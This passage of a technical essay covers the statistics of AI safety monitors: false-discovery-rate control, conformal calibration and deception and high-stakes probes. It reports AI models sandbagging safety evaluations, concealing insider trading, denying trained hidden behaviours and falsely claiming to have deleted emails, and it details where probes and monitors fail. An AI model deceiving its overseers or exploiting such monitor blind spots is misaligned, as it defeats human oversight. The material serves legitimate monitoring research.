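| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.05 | yes |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.07 | no |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.08 | no |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.09 | no |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | no |

The fifth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure raises five alarms. One of them is for the fourth test, even though its p-value is above its own limit. Bonferroni would use a limit of 0.01 for every test and raise two alarms.

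If a developer raises an alarm for every p-value up to some cut-off t, and there is nothing to detect in most tests, about mt of the R alarms will be false, a share of mt/R. Keeping this share below α means keeping t below αR/m, and the procedure picks the highest cut-off that satisfies this. More real signals produce more small p-values, which increases R and raises the cut-off. If the three smallest p-values in the table had instead been 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the smallest would have been 0.043, against a limit of 0.01, and the procedure would have raised no alarms.

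Whether a conversation raises an alarm depends partly on what other people typed that day. This is statistically sensible, but it would be hard to explain to a user who lost their account because of an alarm.

### Storey's and Efron's Bayesian reading

When the p-values are independent, Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure holds the FDR to π₀α, where π₀ is the share of tests with nothing to find. If π₀ is well below 1, the procedure is stricter than it needs to be. John Storey proposed estimating π₀ from the large p-values, since real signals rarely produce them:

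estimated π₀ = (1 + number of p-values above λ) / (m(1 − λ))

With λ set to 0.5, three p-values in the table are above λ, and the estimate of π₀ is 4/5. The developer can then run the procedure with a target of 0.10/0.8, or 12.5%. This adjustment doesn't help a monitor, because π₀ for its traffic is about 0.99999.

Storey and Bradley Efron also gave the FDR a Bayesian interpretation. If each case is harmful with some prior probability, the FDR at a threshold is roughly the probability that a case is benign given that its score reached the threshold. Efron's *local* FDR is the same probability for a case with exactly the score z. Perets and Mannor (2026), in *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces*, give it as

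local FDR(z) = π₀f₀(z) / (π₀f₀(z) + π₁f₁(z))

where π₁ is the base rate and f₀ and f₁ describe how often benign and harmful cases produce the score z. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a score must be about 100,000 times as common among harmful cases as among benign ones before an alarm is as likely to be true as false. For a local FDR of 10% it must be about 900,000 times as common. Alarms that only just reach the threshold are false more often than the average alarm, so reviewers with limited time should start with the highest scores.

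Efron also noticed that in large studies the bulk of the scores often doesn't follow the curve that theory predicts for cases with nothing to find. He suggested fitting an *empirical null*, a curve estimated from the middle of the observed scores. This looks attractive for a monitor because nearly all of its traffic is benign, but the developer would still have to extend the fitted curve into the far tail, where the formula for brain-imaging clusters was least reliable. A developer with enough benign conversations can avoid this problem by not using a curve.

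### Turning a score into a p-value

A probe or dictionary feature produces scores, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs p-values. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a conversion that relies only on ranking. The developer sets aside a calibration set of n benign conversations that played no part in training the detector, and scores them. A new conversation then gets the p-value

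p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

Suppose four of 999 calibration conversations score at least as high as the new one. Its p-value is then 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the new conversation is benign and resembles the calibration set, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 0.5% chance of a p-value of 0.005 or lower. This holds for any distribution of scores. However, with n calibration conversations, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1).

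These *conformal* p-values are not independent, because every new conversation is compared with the same calibration set. If that set happens to have unusually low scores, all the p-values will be too small. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still keeps the FDR within its target, provided that each conversation has one score and the benign conversations are independent. But the dependence does inflate the false alarm rate of Fisher's combination test, which combines many p-values to test whether a batch contains anything unusual. With three times as many test cases as calibration cases and a nominal error rate of 5%, it raises a false alarm for 20.5% of harmless batches. A developer who used it to test a whole day's traffic at once could have this problem.

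The proof also covers only the average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, and a developer usually has just one. Bates and colleagues measured the difference on public datasets with a target FDR of 20%. For credit card fraud, the FDR averaged 19.1%, but it was at least 22.8% in the worst tenth of random splits. For abnormal mammograms, the figures were 18.7% and 28.6%. They then adjusted the p-values so that the target would hold for at least 90% of calibration sets, which reduced detection from 68% to 61% for fraud and from 18% to 6% for mammograms. Outliers made up 10% of each test set, which made these conditions far easier than those a monitor faces.

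### Fifty features and a million conversations

Consider a service with 1 million conversations a day and a panel of 50 dictionary features. Testing every feature on every conversation makes 50 million tests. With a target FDR of 10% and 200 alarms, the cut-off is

0.10 × 200 / 50,000,000 = 0.0000004

or 4 in 10 million. Benign conversations would produce about 20 false alarms at this cut-off, a tenth of the 200.

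A conformal p-value can only be that small if the calibration set has about 2.5 million benign conversations. Equivalently, Deng and Fu (2026) write in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* that the procedure raises either no alarms or at least m/(α(n + 1)). This minimum is 200 alarms with 2.5 million calibration conversations and 2,000 with 250,000. With the smaller set, a day with 150 harmful conversations would produce no alarms, even if each one scored higher than every calibration conversation.

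Geneticists have the same difficulty. Perets and Mannor estimate that a study of a million genetic markers would need about 100 million draws from the null distribution per marker to resolve the smallest p-values it relies on. They propose pooling information between related tests, which might also work for features with similar meanings.

A developer with a small calibration set can use randomness to get some p-values below the cut-off. When a conversation scores above the whole calibration set, the developer replaces its p-value of 1/(n + 1) with a random number between zero and 1/(n + 1). Deng and Fu prove that this keeps the FDR under control when the random draws are independent of the scores, but which of the top conversations raise alarms is then random. Giving the smallest random numbers to the highest scores breaks the guarantee. In a simulation with 19 calibration cases and a target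 of 5%, independent draws gave an FDR of about 2.5%, while draws sorted by score gave 31% to 36%. Deng and Fu conclude that randomness doesn't generally replace a larger calibration set.

The Bonferroni correction is far more demanding. To hold the chance of any false alarm to 10%, a test could raise an alarm only if its p-value were 2 in a billion or less. Measuring p-values that small would require a calibration set of 500 million conversations, or 500 days of the service's traffic.

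The figure of 200 alarms is also of limited use because each alarm covers one feature in a conversation, while a reviewer opens whole conversations. Suppose every harmful conversation sets off alarms on five related features, and each false alarm is the only alarm in its conversation. The 180 true alarms then come from 36 conversations and the 20 false ones from 20. Of these 56 conversations, 36% are benign, even though the panel met its 10% target for false alarms.

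### Combining the features first

A developer can avoid much of this by combining the 50 features into one score per conversation before calculating any p-values, which leaves 1 million tests. With 200 alarms, the cut-off becomes 2 in 100,000, and a calibration set of 50,000 conversations is large enough to give p-values that small. Each alarm now corresponds to one conversation, which is also the unit the reviewer counts. Correlation between features no longer affects the guarantee, because the calibration conversations have the same correlations. The result of Bates and colleagues applies because each conversation has a single score.

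How much detection improves depends on how the developer combines the features. The simplest way is to put their scores on a common scale and take the largest. If the features are independent, each one still has a false-positive rate of about 4 in 10 million. The calibration set can be smaller only because taking the maximum pools the scores from all the features, and 50,000 conversations supply 2.5 million scores.

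When harm leaves a faint trace in many features, summing their scores can detect it much better than testing each feature separately. As an extreme example, suppose 50 independent features have normally distributed benign scores, and a harmful conversation raises each score by one standard deviation. Testing each feature at a false alarm rate of 4 in 10 million would catch about 0.2% of harmful conversations, while testing the sum at a rate of 2 in 100,000 would catch 99.8%. The gain would be smaller in practice because real features overlap, and a sum does badly when harm shows up strongly in only one feature. A trained classifier can learn how much weight to give each feature, but it needs labelled examples that are in neither the calibration set nor the test set.

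A calibration set of 50,000 conversations is also only the minimum for raising alarms. Bates and colleagues show that the relative spread of the true false-positive rate is about 1/√(nt), where n is the number of calibration conversations and t is the rate the developer intended. With 50,000 conversations and a cut-off of 2 in 100,000, nt is 1 and the spread is about 100%. The developer would expect 20 false alarms a day, but 5% of calibration sets would give 60 or more. Reducing the spread to 10% would take 5 million conversations.

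Much of the need for calibration data comes from the 10% FDR target. An FDR of 99% could be acceptable for a monitor whose alarms only go to a second classifier. If 180 alarms were real, the monitor would raise 18,000 in total, with a cut-off of about 1.8%. About 5,600 calibration conversations would then reduce the spread to 10%.

### Traffic that never ends

Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure needs all the p-values before it can start. A developer who runs it at midnight on the day's traffic may learn of a harmful conversation almost 24 hours late. To act on each conversation immediately, the monitor needs a threshold that depends only on earlier conversations.

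Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed *alpha-investing* for this purpose in 2008. The monitor starts with a budget of permitted error, called its *alpha-wealth*. Each test uses some of the budget, and each alarm restores some. As *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) explains, testing can continue indefinitely without the thresholds shrinking to zero, but only if discoveries (here, alarms) keep occurring.

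Javanmard and Montanari's method, LORD (Levels based On Recent Discovery), ties each threshold to the times of past alarms. In one version, the threshold for test t is

αₜ = γₜW₀ + (α − W₀) × (sum of γₜ₋ₛ over all earlier alarm times s)

Here α is the target FDR, W₀ is the starting wealth, and γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … is a fixed sequence of positive, decreasing weights that sum to 1. The first term allocates the starting wealth. The second adds a contribution from each past alarm, which is largest just after the alarm and then fades.

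Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, works through five tests with a target of 5% and a starting wealth of 0.005:

| Test | p-value | Threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | no |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | yes |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | no |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | no |

The first discovery raises the next threshold about ninefold. Most of that increase is gone by the third test, and the second discovery restores it.

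This scheme works poorly for rare events. Ramdas and colleagues show that LORD effectively keeps the sum of all thresholds so far, divided by the number of alarms, at or below α. If there is one alarm per 100,000 conversations and the target is 10%, the average threshold can't exceed 1 in a million. Before the first alarm, the threshold can fall even lower. With a starting wealth of 0.05 and the weights Sargsyan used, it is about 0.003 for the first conversation and about 1.5 in 100 million for the 100,000th. If the first harmful conversation arrives that late, the monitor will almost certainly miss it. Statisticians call this exhaustion of the budget alpha-death.

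Ramdas and colleagues' SAFFRON method makes the budget last longer by deducting from it only for tests with p-values above a set level, usually 0.5. For endless streams of tests, it is the counterpart of Storey's correction, and it helps when a large share of the tests are real signals. On traffic that is almost entirely benign, it should do little better than LORD.

The guarantees also depend on how the p-values relate to one another. According to *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015), alpha-investing controls the marginal FDR but not, in general, the FDR itself. Javanmard and Montanari prove that LORD controls the FDR when the p-values of benign cases are independent of all the others. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends the result for both LORD and SAFFRON to p-values with positive, *local* dependence, where each depends only on its near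 neighbours in time. That might describe several messages in a row from the same user, but not conformal p-values, which share a calibration set and so depend on one another however far apart they are. Javanmard and Montanari also have a result for general dependence, but *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) argues that it requires strictly uniform p-values and also suffers from alpha-death.

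*E-values* make it possible to control the FDR under any form of dependence. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 over benign cases. It is like the payout on a bet of 1 that a conversation is harmful, at odds that would at best break even on benign traffic. A version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure raises alarms for the k largest e-values if the smallest of them is at least m/(αk). For 200 alarms on the 50-feature panel, each of the 200 e-values would have to be at least 2.5 million.

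The average of several e-values is also an e-value, however correlated they are. A developer can therefore average the e-values of the 50 features in each conversation and require an average of only 50,000, although if a single feature responds, its e-value must still reach 2.5 million. *e-GAI* (2025) adapts LORD and SAFFRON to e-values for endless streams. The disadvantage of e-values is that someone has to design the bet behind them. Doing this well requires a fair idea of how harmful conversations will score, and a poor bet rarely produces a large e-value.

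### Uses on language models

Researchers have applied these methods to language models mostly for tasks other than screening conversations for harm. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to study how a model's behaviour changes after further training or editing. One language model read replies from the original and altered models and proposed a difference between them. A second model judged how well new replies fitted that difference, without being told which model had written them. The researchers tested these judgements statistically to get a p-value for each proposed difference, and set the FDR at 5%.

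On one set of prompts, about 108 of 135 proposals passed when the alteration was training on another model's reasoning, and about 41 passed when it was an edit to the model's factual knowledge. With 108 discoveries in 135 tests, the cut-off is 0.05 × 108/135, or 0.04, which is only slightly stricter than the uncorrected 0.05. The same formula gave a cut-off of 4 in 10 million for the panel of 50 features because alarms there are so few relative to the number of tests.

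Sargsyan applied LORD to AI systems that propose and test scientific hypotheses. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses and a target FDR of 5%, the FDR was about 1%, compared with 41% when every test used a fixed threshold of 0.05. *FissionGuard* (2026) uses FDR control to detect watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a developer plants in a model's output so that others can recognise it.

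### Correlated features

If a developer tests the 50 features separately, the p-values within a conversation can depend on one another in ways that the proof by Bates and colleagues doesn't cover. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed in 2001 that the original procedure is safe under a particular form of positive dependence. They also showed that under any dependence whatever it is enough to divide the target by

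1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

which is close to the natural logarithm of m plus 0.58. For 50 million tests, the sum is about 18.3. The cut-off for 200 alarms falls from 4 in 10 million to about 2 in 100 million, and the calibration set grows from 2.5 million conversations to about 46 million.

This penalty is probably excessive for most panels, because related features tend to fire together, and the original procedure can often remain valid under this kind of positive dependence. But dictionary features may not meet this condition, because some sparse autoencoders allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once, so one feature firing can prevent another from firing. Testing one combined score avoids the need to assume positive dependence.

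Correlated features can raise false alarms in bursts even when the FDR is under control. On a day with no harmful conversations, every alarm is false. A 10% FDR target keeps the chance of any alarm on such a day to at most 10%, but it doesn't limit how many alarms can occur together.

### Harmful conversations in the calibration set

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, an unscreened calibration set of 2.5 million conversations contains about 25 harmful ones, which make a new harmful conversation less likely to raise an alarm. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured the effect of such contamination on six image datasets. With an intended false-positive rate of 1%, the actual rate was 0.8% when 1% of the calibration set was outliers, and 0.4% when 5% was. In the 5% case, the detector would have caught almost twice as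 many outliers with a clean calibration set.

The damage is worse when the cut-off is at the floor. If one hidden harmful conversation outranks a new one on the relevant feature, the new conversation's p-value doubles from 4 to 8 in 10 million. The procedure would then have to raise 400 alarms instead of 200 for its cut-off to reach that p-value.

Deleting the highest calibration scores to remove contamination can raise the false-positive rate, because some of those scores belong to unusual but benign conversations. When Bashari and colleagues deleted as many top scores as there were outliers, the rate rose to 1.7% with 1% contamination and 3.6% with 5%. When they instead labelled the 50 highest-scoring cases and removed only the true outliers, the rate stayed at or below 1% and they recovered most of the lost detection power.

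Labelling the top 50 conversations for each feature in the panel would mean reading up to 2,500 conversations, which would take one person about 26 working days at five minutes each. That seems manageable, but the theorem behind the method covers only a limited number of labels. With a cut-off of 4 in 10 million and 2.5 million calibration conversations, the limit is one label. In one experiment the method kept working beyond its limit. Bashari and colleagues attribute this partly to the outliers not trying to evade detection, but users of a monitored model may try to.

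### When the traffic drifts

Ranking works only if new benign conversations resemble the calibration set. Suppose an app for crime writers starts using the service and sends 10,000 of the million daily conversations. If 1 in 100 of them triggers a feature, the panel will produce 100 false alarms a day on top of the expected 20. The procedure will count them as discoveries and loosen the cut-off for all other conversations.

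A developer can watch for such changes, but the usual tool is unreliable. Many companies calculate a *population stability index*, which compares the share of traffic in each of several categories before and after, and treat values above 0.10 as a moderate change and values above 0.25 as a significant one. Ba (2026) argues in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that these fixed cut-offs have no statistical basis, because the index varies with the sample size and the number of categories. By the formula Ba recommends, the index for two samples of 100 conversations in five categories would exceed 0.10 about 29% of the time with no drift. With 100,000 conversations in each sample, an index of 0.0002 would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

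Ba proposes calculating a proper p-value for each monitored feature and applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure across them. This would catch a broad shift in traffic but could easily miss a change confined to the highest scores, the ones that matter for alarms. If the share of benign conversations above each feature's cut-off doubled from 4 to 8 in 10 million, a day's traffic would contain on average 0.4 more of them per feature. No test of the overall distribution would detect this, yet the panel's false alarms would double from 20 to 40.

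### Which harms the monitor misses

A procedure can have a low FDR and still detect almost nothing. On ALOI, another dataset that Bates and colleagues tested, the FDR was 2.5% against a target of 20%, and the detection rate was zero to three decimal places.

The FDR also gives every alarm equal weight. Suppose that the panel's 180 true alarms all come from five features that detect spam and other common abuse. The other 45 features, some of which are meant to detect much more serious harms, still produce about 0.4 false alarms each, or 18 in total. Reviewers who specialise in those harms would see only false alarms, even though the panel's FDR is 10%.

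A developer can instead run the procedure separately for each kind of harm and choose a different target for each. For example, a single feature for biological weapons might be monitored on a day when two of the million conversations are real cases. With a target of 90% false alarms, the procedure could raise 20 alarms at a cut-off of 1.8 in 100,000. That cut-off is 45 times looser than the one for the whole panel, and reviewers would get 18 false alarms that day.

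## Research probes for deception and high-stakes requests at a 1% false-positive rate

Researchers often report how many harmful cases a probe catches when it flags 1% of benign ones. They fix the false-positive rate because probes' raw scores have no common scale. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, note that no single threshold works for probes fitted in two different ways, or for both familiar and unfamiliar data. Setting each probe's threshold to flag 1% of the same benign examples makes the probes comparable. Researchers can also measure a 1% rate with the data they have, because it allows 15 false alarms on 1,500 benign examples, while a rate of 1 in 100,000 would allow none.

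The detection rate at 1% false positives can look very different from the AUROC. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents through everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and trained probes to spot reports that misled the user. They give an AUROC of 0.979, but a detection rate of only 18.9% at 1% false positives and 56.8% at 2%. If 1 run in 1,000 were deceptive, Bayes' rule would give a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 1.9% at the first threshold and 2.8% at the second. A stricter threshold normally raises precision, but this one lowers it because it halves the false alarms while removing about two-thirds of the true ones.

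A detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate doesn't account for the base rate or show how well a probe would detect its target at the much lower false-positive rates that a busy service needs. It also depends heavily on which benign examples the researchers chose.

### The Apollo deception probe

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, the starting point for many later studies. They trained their probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

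*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that the training examples come in pairs. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other a deceptive one. The researchers insert the same true statement as the model's reply to both prompts and ignore its end, so the probe uses only the activations from a fragment such as "The blue whale is the". The words are identical, so any difference in the activations must come from the instruction. The researchers train a logistic regression to tell the two apart, hoping that it learns to recognise an intention to deceive.

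The probe scores each token in a new reply and averages the results. The threshold comes from replies to Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests unrelated to deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on cases in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations, and reported AUROCs above 0.96. According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate.

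Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute rebuilt the probe and could match the reported performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the published code. The code pooled the tokens from all the Alpaca replies and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the token scores. The method as described would average the scores within each reply first, then take the 99th percentile of those averages. Correcting this lowered detection on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

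A threshold set on pooled token scores can flag more than 1% of benign replies. Suppose 97 of 100 benign replies are 200 tokens long and score low, while the other three are five tokens long and score high throughout. The short replies contribute only 15 of the 19,415 tokens, so the 99th percentile of token scores lies among the low ones. All three short replies exceed it, and the probe flags at least 3% of replies. Short replies may not be the cause in the Apollo case, but the threshold has to be set on the same unit as the alarm, which here is the whole reply.

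At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the correction lowers precision only from 8.8% to 6.8%. A different mix of benign traffic could lower it more. If a service carried enough fiction and role-play to raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 5%, precision would be 1.9% even with 96% detection.

### Honest answers that resemble lies

Bajwa and Poesio report that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found relatively similar performance when they compared deceptive replies with honest ones instead of unrelated chat. Natarajan and colleagues later got worse results when they applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 across ten datasets. It was 0.984 where the prompt simply told the model to lie, but 0.374 on a set of questions that pressured the model to deny known facts. A value below 0.5 means the probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive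 than lies.

The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In another case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe scored the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe scores true answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

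They recommend training a separate probe for each kind of deception. Using the best probe for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but they chose those probes after seeing the results, which inflates the figure as it did the brain-imaging correlations. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance. Running all 16 specialised probes, each at a 1% false-positive rate, would flag about 15% of benign cases if they fired independently, and probably fewer in practice because many are strongly correlated.

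*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and in the role of someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther. On Llama 3.3 70B, the Apollo probe separated the assistant's true answers from the role-players' false ones with an AUROC of 0.862. But the two sets of answers followed different system prompts, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the role. When the true and false answers both followed the same role prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438. For a second Apollo probe, trained on role-play scenarios, it fell from 0.941 to 0.819.

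One cause seems to be that the first probe responds to disobedience. The researchers asked questions such as "What is 7+6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets, and compared the correct but disobedient "(13)" with the obedient but incorrect "[11]". The probe's AUROC on this test was 0.170, so it usually rated the correct answer as more deceptive. This would also explain the Boeing case. A monitor with this fault would raise false alarms when an honest model declined an instruction to mislead someone.

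Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe on examples that included orders to answer incorrectly. It reached an AUROC of 0.976 with the shared role prompt and passed their other tests. They expect that many confounding cues remain undiscovered. A probe with an AUROC that high can still detect poorly at a 1% false-positive rate, as the AgentDecept figures show.

### High-stakes requests

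In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a model's response could have serious real-world consequences. Many such conversations are harmless in intent, such as requests for medical or investment advice.

The researchers trained their probes entirely on messages written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. When they asked it directly for high- and low-stakes messages, the results relied too much on particular words, so they had it invent situations first and then write messages for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. In one pair, one user wants help assessing the risk that a dam will fail, and another wants ideas for a popular park. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded messages that it rated 4 to 7 or was unsure about. Finally, they removed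 messages that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "minor".

The main probe reads activations from layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers and learns how much weight to give each token. McKenzie and colleagues tested it on six datasets, including chatbot conversations, medical notes and mental health discussions, with an average AUROC above 0.91. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model they used as a monitor caught 55%. However, the probe uses around a million times less compute than such monitors because it reuses activations the model has already computed.

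Half of each test set is high-stakes, which is unlikely to be true of ordinary traffic. The table shows what share of alarms would be correct at other base rates, if the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same. It includes the corrected Apollo result for comparison.

| Base rate | High-stakes probe (43% detected) | Best language model monitor (55%) | Apollo deception probe, corrected (73.2%) |
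|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 83% | 86% | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.43% | 0.55% | 0.73% |

The base rate matters far more than the choice of detector. High-stakes requests may be fairly common on a general chatbot and very common in a medical app, where a probe like this could work well alone. If the probe's target occurred only 1 time in 1,000, about 96% of its alarms would be false.

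The real false-positive rate could easily be higher than 1%. McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous conversations, where one would expect many of the mistakes, from the test sets as well as the training data. The smallest test set has 86 conversations, half of them low-stakes, so a single false alarm there gives a rate of 2.3%. The probe also misfires on particular words. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, and changed its classification when the researchers deleted "emergency".

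Training a probe on examples from the setting where it will be used can improve it. Adding 32 labelled conversations from the same source as the test data raised the average AUROC noticeably, and with enough of them the probe outperformed a prompted Llama 3.3 70B. Even with 256 such conversations, a probe did better if it had also trained on the synthetic messages. These gains are in AUROC, so we can't tell from them how much detection improved at a 1% false-positive rate.

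Such examples would be slow to collect for a rare event. McKenzie and colleagues used equal numbers of high- and low-stakes conversations, so a set of 256 examples includes 128 high-stakes ones. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, someone would have to read about 128,000 randomly chosen conversations to find that many. Searching among the probe's own alarms would be much quicker, but it would mostly find the kinds of cases the probe already catches.

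### Lies unlike the training examples

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, November 2025) collects several kinds of lies told by open models. Cooney and colleagues report that Apollo-style probes did little better than chance on many of them. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained new probes for Mistral Small 3.1 and tested them on four parts of the benchmark. A logistic regression probe reading a fairly early layer had an AUROC of 0.76 when the model lied about itself, for instance by claiming to be human. The AUROC was 0.64 when the model gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions that appeared to serve a harmful purpose, 0.40 when it denied knowing the user's gender, and 0.14 when it denied knowing how to do something hazardous. Using a deeper layer raised the first AUROC to 0.84 but lowered the second to 0.31.

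The multiple-choice test also shows that a detection rate can mislead on its own. The early-layer probe caught 96% of the lies at its default threshold, but the area under its ROC curve was only 0.64. Detection can't fall below 96% at higher false-positive rates, so the area must be at least 0.96 × (1 − f), where f is the false-positive rate at the default threshold. With an area of 0.64, f must be at least a third, which means the probe also flagged at least a third of the honest answers.

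Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes on each dataset's own examples, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. These probes reached AUROCs between 0.75 and 1.00. The activations therefore contain usable information about these lies, but probes trained on other lies often fail to detect it.

A developer might worry most about models that have learned during training to lie unprompted. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One of them treats the user as a woman, choosing feminine endings when it translates the user's words into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender when asked. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers that raise no alarm) fell from a median of 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained models.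 The gap between its detection rate and its false-positive rate therefore shrank from 70 percentage points to 4. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, which suggests that the Alpaca threshold was badly placed for these models.

Their own probe, which reads the activations while the model answers the question "did you lie?", did somewhat better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65. The evidence on prompted lies was more encouraging, since all the detectors tended to work better on the more capable of the 31 models tested, which ranged from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Nobody yet knows whether this also holds for lies that come from training.

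### Uncertain labels

All of these error rates depend on the researchers knowing which answers are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that at present they often don't. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai also co-wrote the Apollo paper. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be following a reflex, as an opossum does when it plays dead, rather than deceiving strategically.

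Role-play makes labelling harder still. One prompt in MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its rigid posture and steady voice, then assured the President that all the documents were secure. MASK would count this as dishonest, but the model seems to have treated the prompt as a writing exercise, and writing a liar's dialogue isn't lying. Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it maintained this so firmly that they think it may have believed it, in which case its answer was honest.

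Even a few wrong labels can ruin a measurement at 1%. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies and has a true false-positive rate of 0.1%, but 1 in 100 of the examples labelled honest is really a lie. The measured false-positive rate is then

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 90% ≈ 1.0%

which is ten times too high. Errors in the other direction lower the measured detection rate. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the answer key behind the multiple-choice part of Liars' Bench, using the samples from Llama 3.3 70B. It disagreed with the key for 34% of the samples labelled as lies. If all of those answers were honest, a perfect detector would appear to catch only 66% of the lies. The checking model makes mistakes too, so this is only a rough indication.

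Wrong labels can also make a probe look better than it is. If the supposed lies are really role-play, a probe that recognises role-play will have a high detection rate on the test even if it cannot catch strategic deception.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a written plan to deceive is strong evidence of deception. Cooney and colleagues used such plans to check their trained models, but this limits the test to deception that a monitor could find by reading the text. A language model that read the written reasoning did best in their study, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, which they attribute partly to this selection. They describe verifying deception as circular, since proving that a model secretly believes something else is itself a form of lie detection. Asking the model is also unreliable, as Llama 3.3 70B confessed to hidden behaviours it didn't have on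 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions.

Zhang and colleagues compare an agent's report with a log of what it did, so they don't have to judge its intentions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, used up its query quota and deleted no emails but reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones, so the label was clear whatever the model intended. This seems the most practical approach for agents, but the judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the nine language models under test. Another limit is that the probes read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the finished transcripts. They can therefore pick up signs of deception in the text, but not in the activations of the agent that wrote it.

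If deception is rare, the flag rate on ordinary traffic gives a rough upper bound on the false-positive rate without any labels. Measuring the detection rate, however, requires examples that are known to be deceptive.

### Probes as first filters

McKenzie and colleagues accept that 43% detection at 1% false positives is too low for a monitor that acts on users directly. They propose using the probe as a first filter, so that a false alarm only leads to a second check by a monitor that uses more compute. This allows a much looser threshold, and they suggest that false-positive rates of 20% to 40% might be acceptable because the probe catches substantially more at those rates. The probe and the language model monitors also make different mistakes, and in their tests combining the two improved the results even with some monitors that were weaker than the probe.

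This is a good answer to the objection about precision, but it makes the detection rate more important. If 1 in 1,000 of a service's 10 million daily conversations were high-stakes, the probe at the 1% threshold would pass about 104,000 conversations to the second monitor, or about a hundredth of the traffic. But it would also drop 5,700 of the 10,000 high-stakes conversations, which the second monitor would never see. A false-positive rate of 20% would catch more of them, but would send about 2 million conversations a day to the second monitor.

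The rule for choosing which conversations to send to the second monitor also has to change when high-stakes conversations are rare. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations with scores closest to the median, where they considered the probe least certain. That works when half of the conversations are high-stakes, because the median then falls near the boundary between the two groups. If only 1 in 1,000 is high-stakes, the median conversation is harmless, and the operator would need to send the highest-scoring conversations instead.

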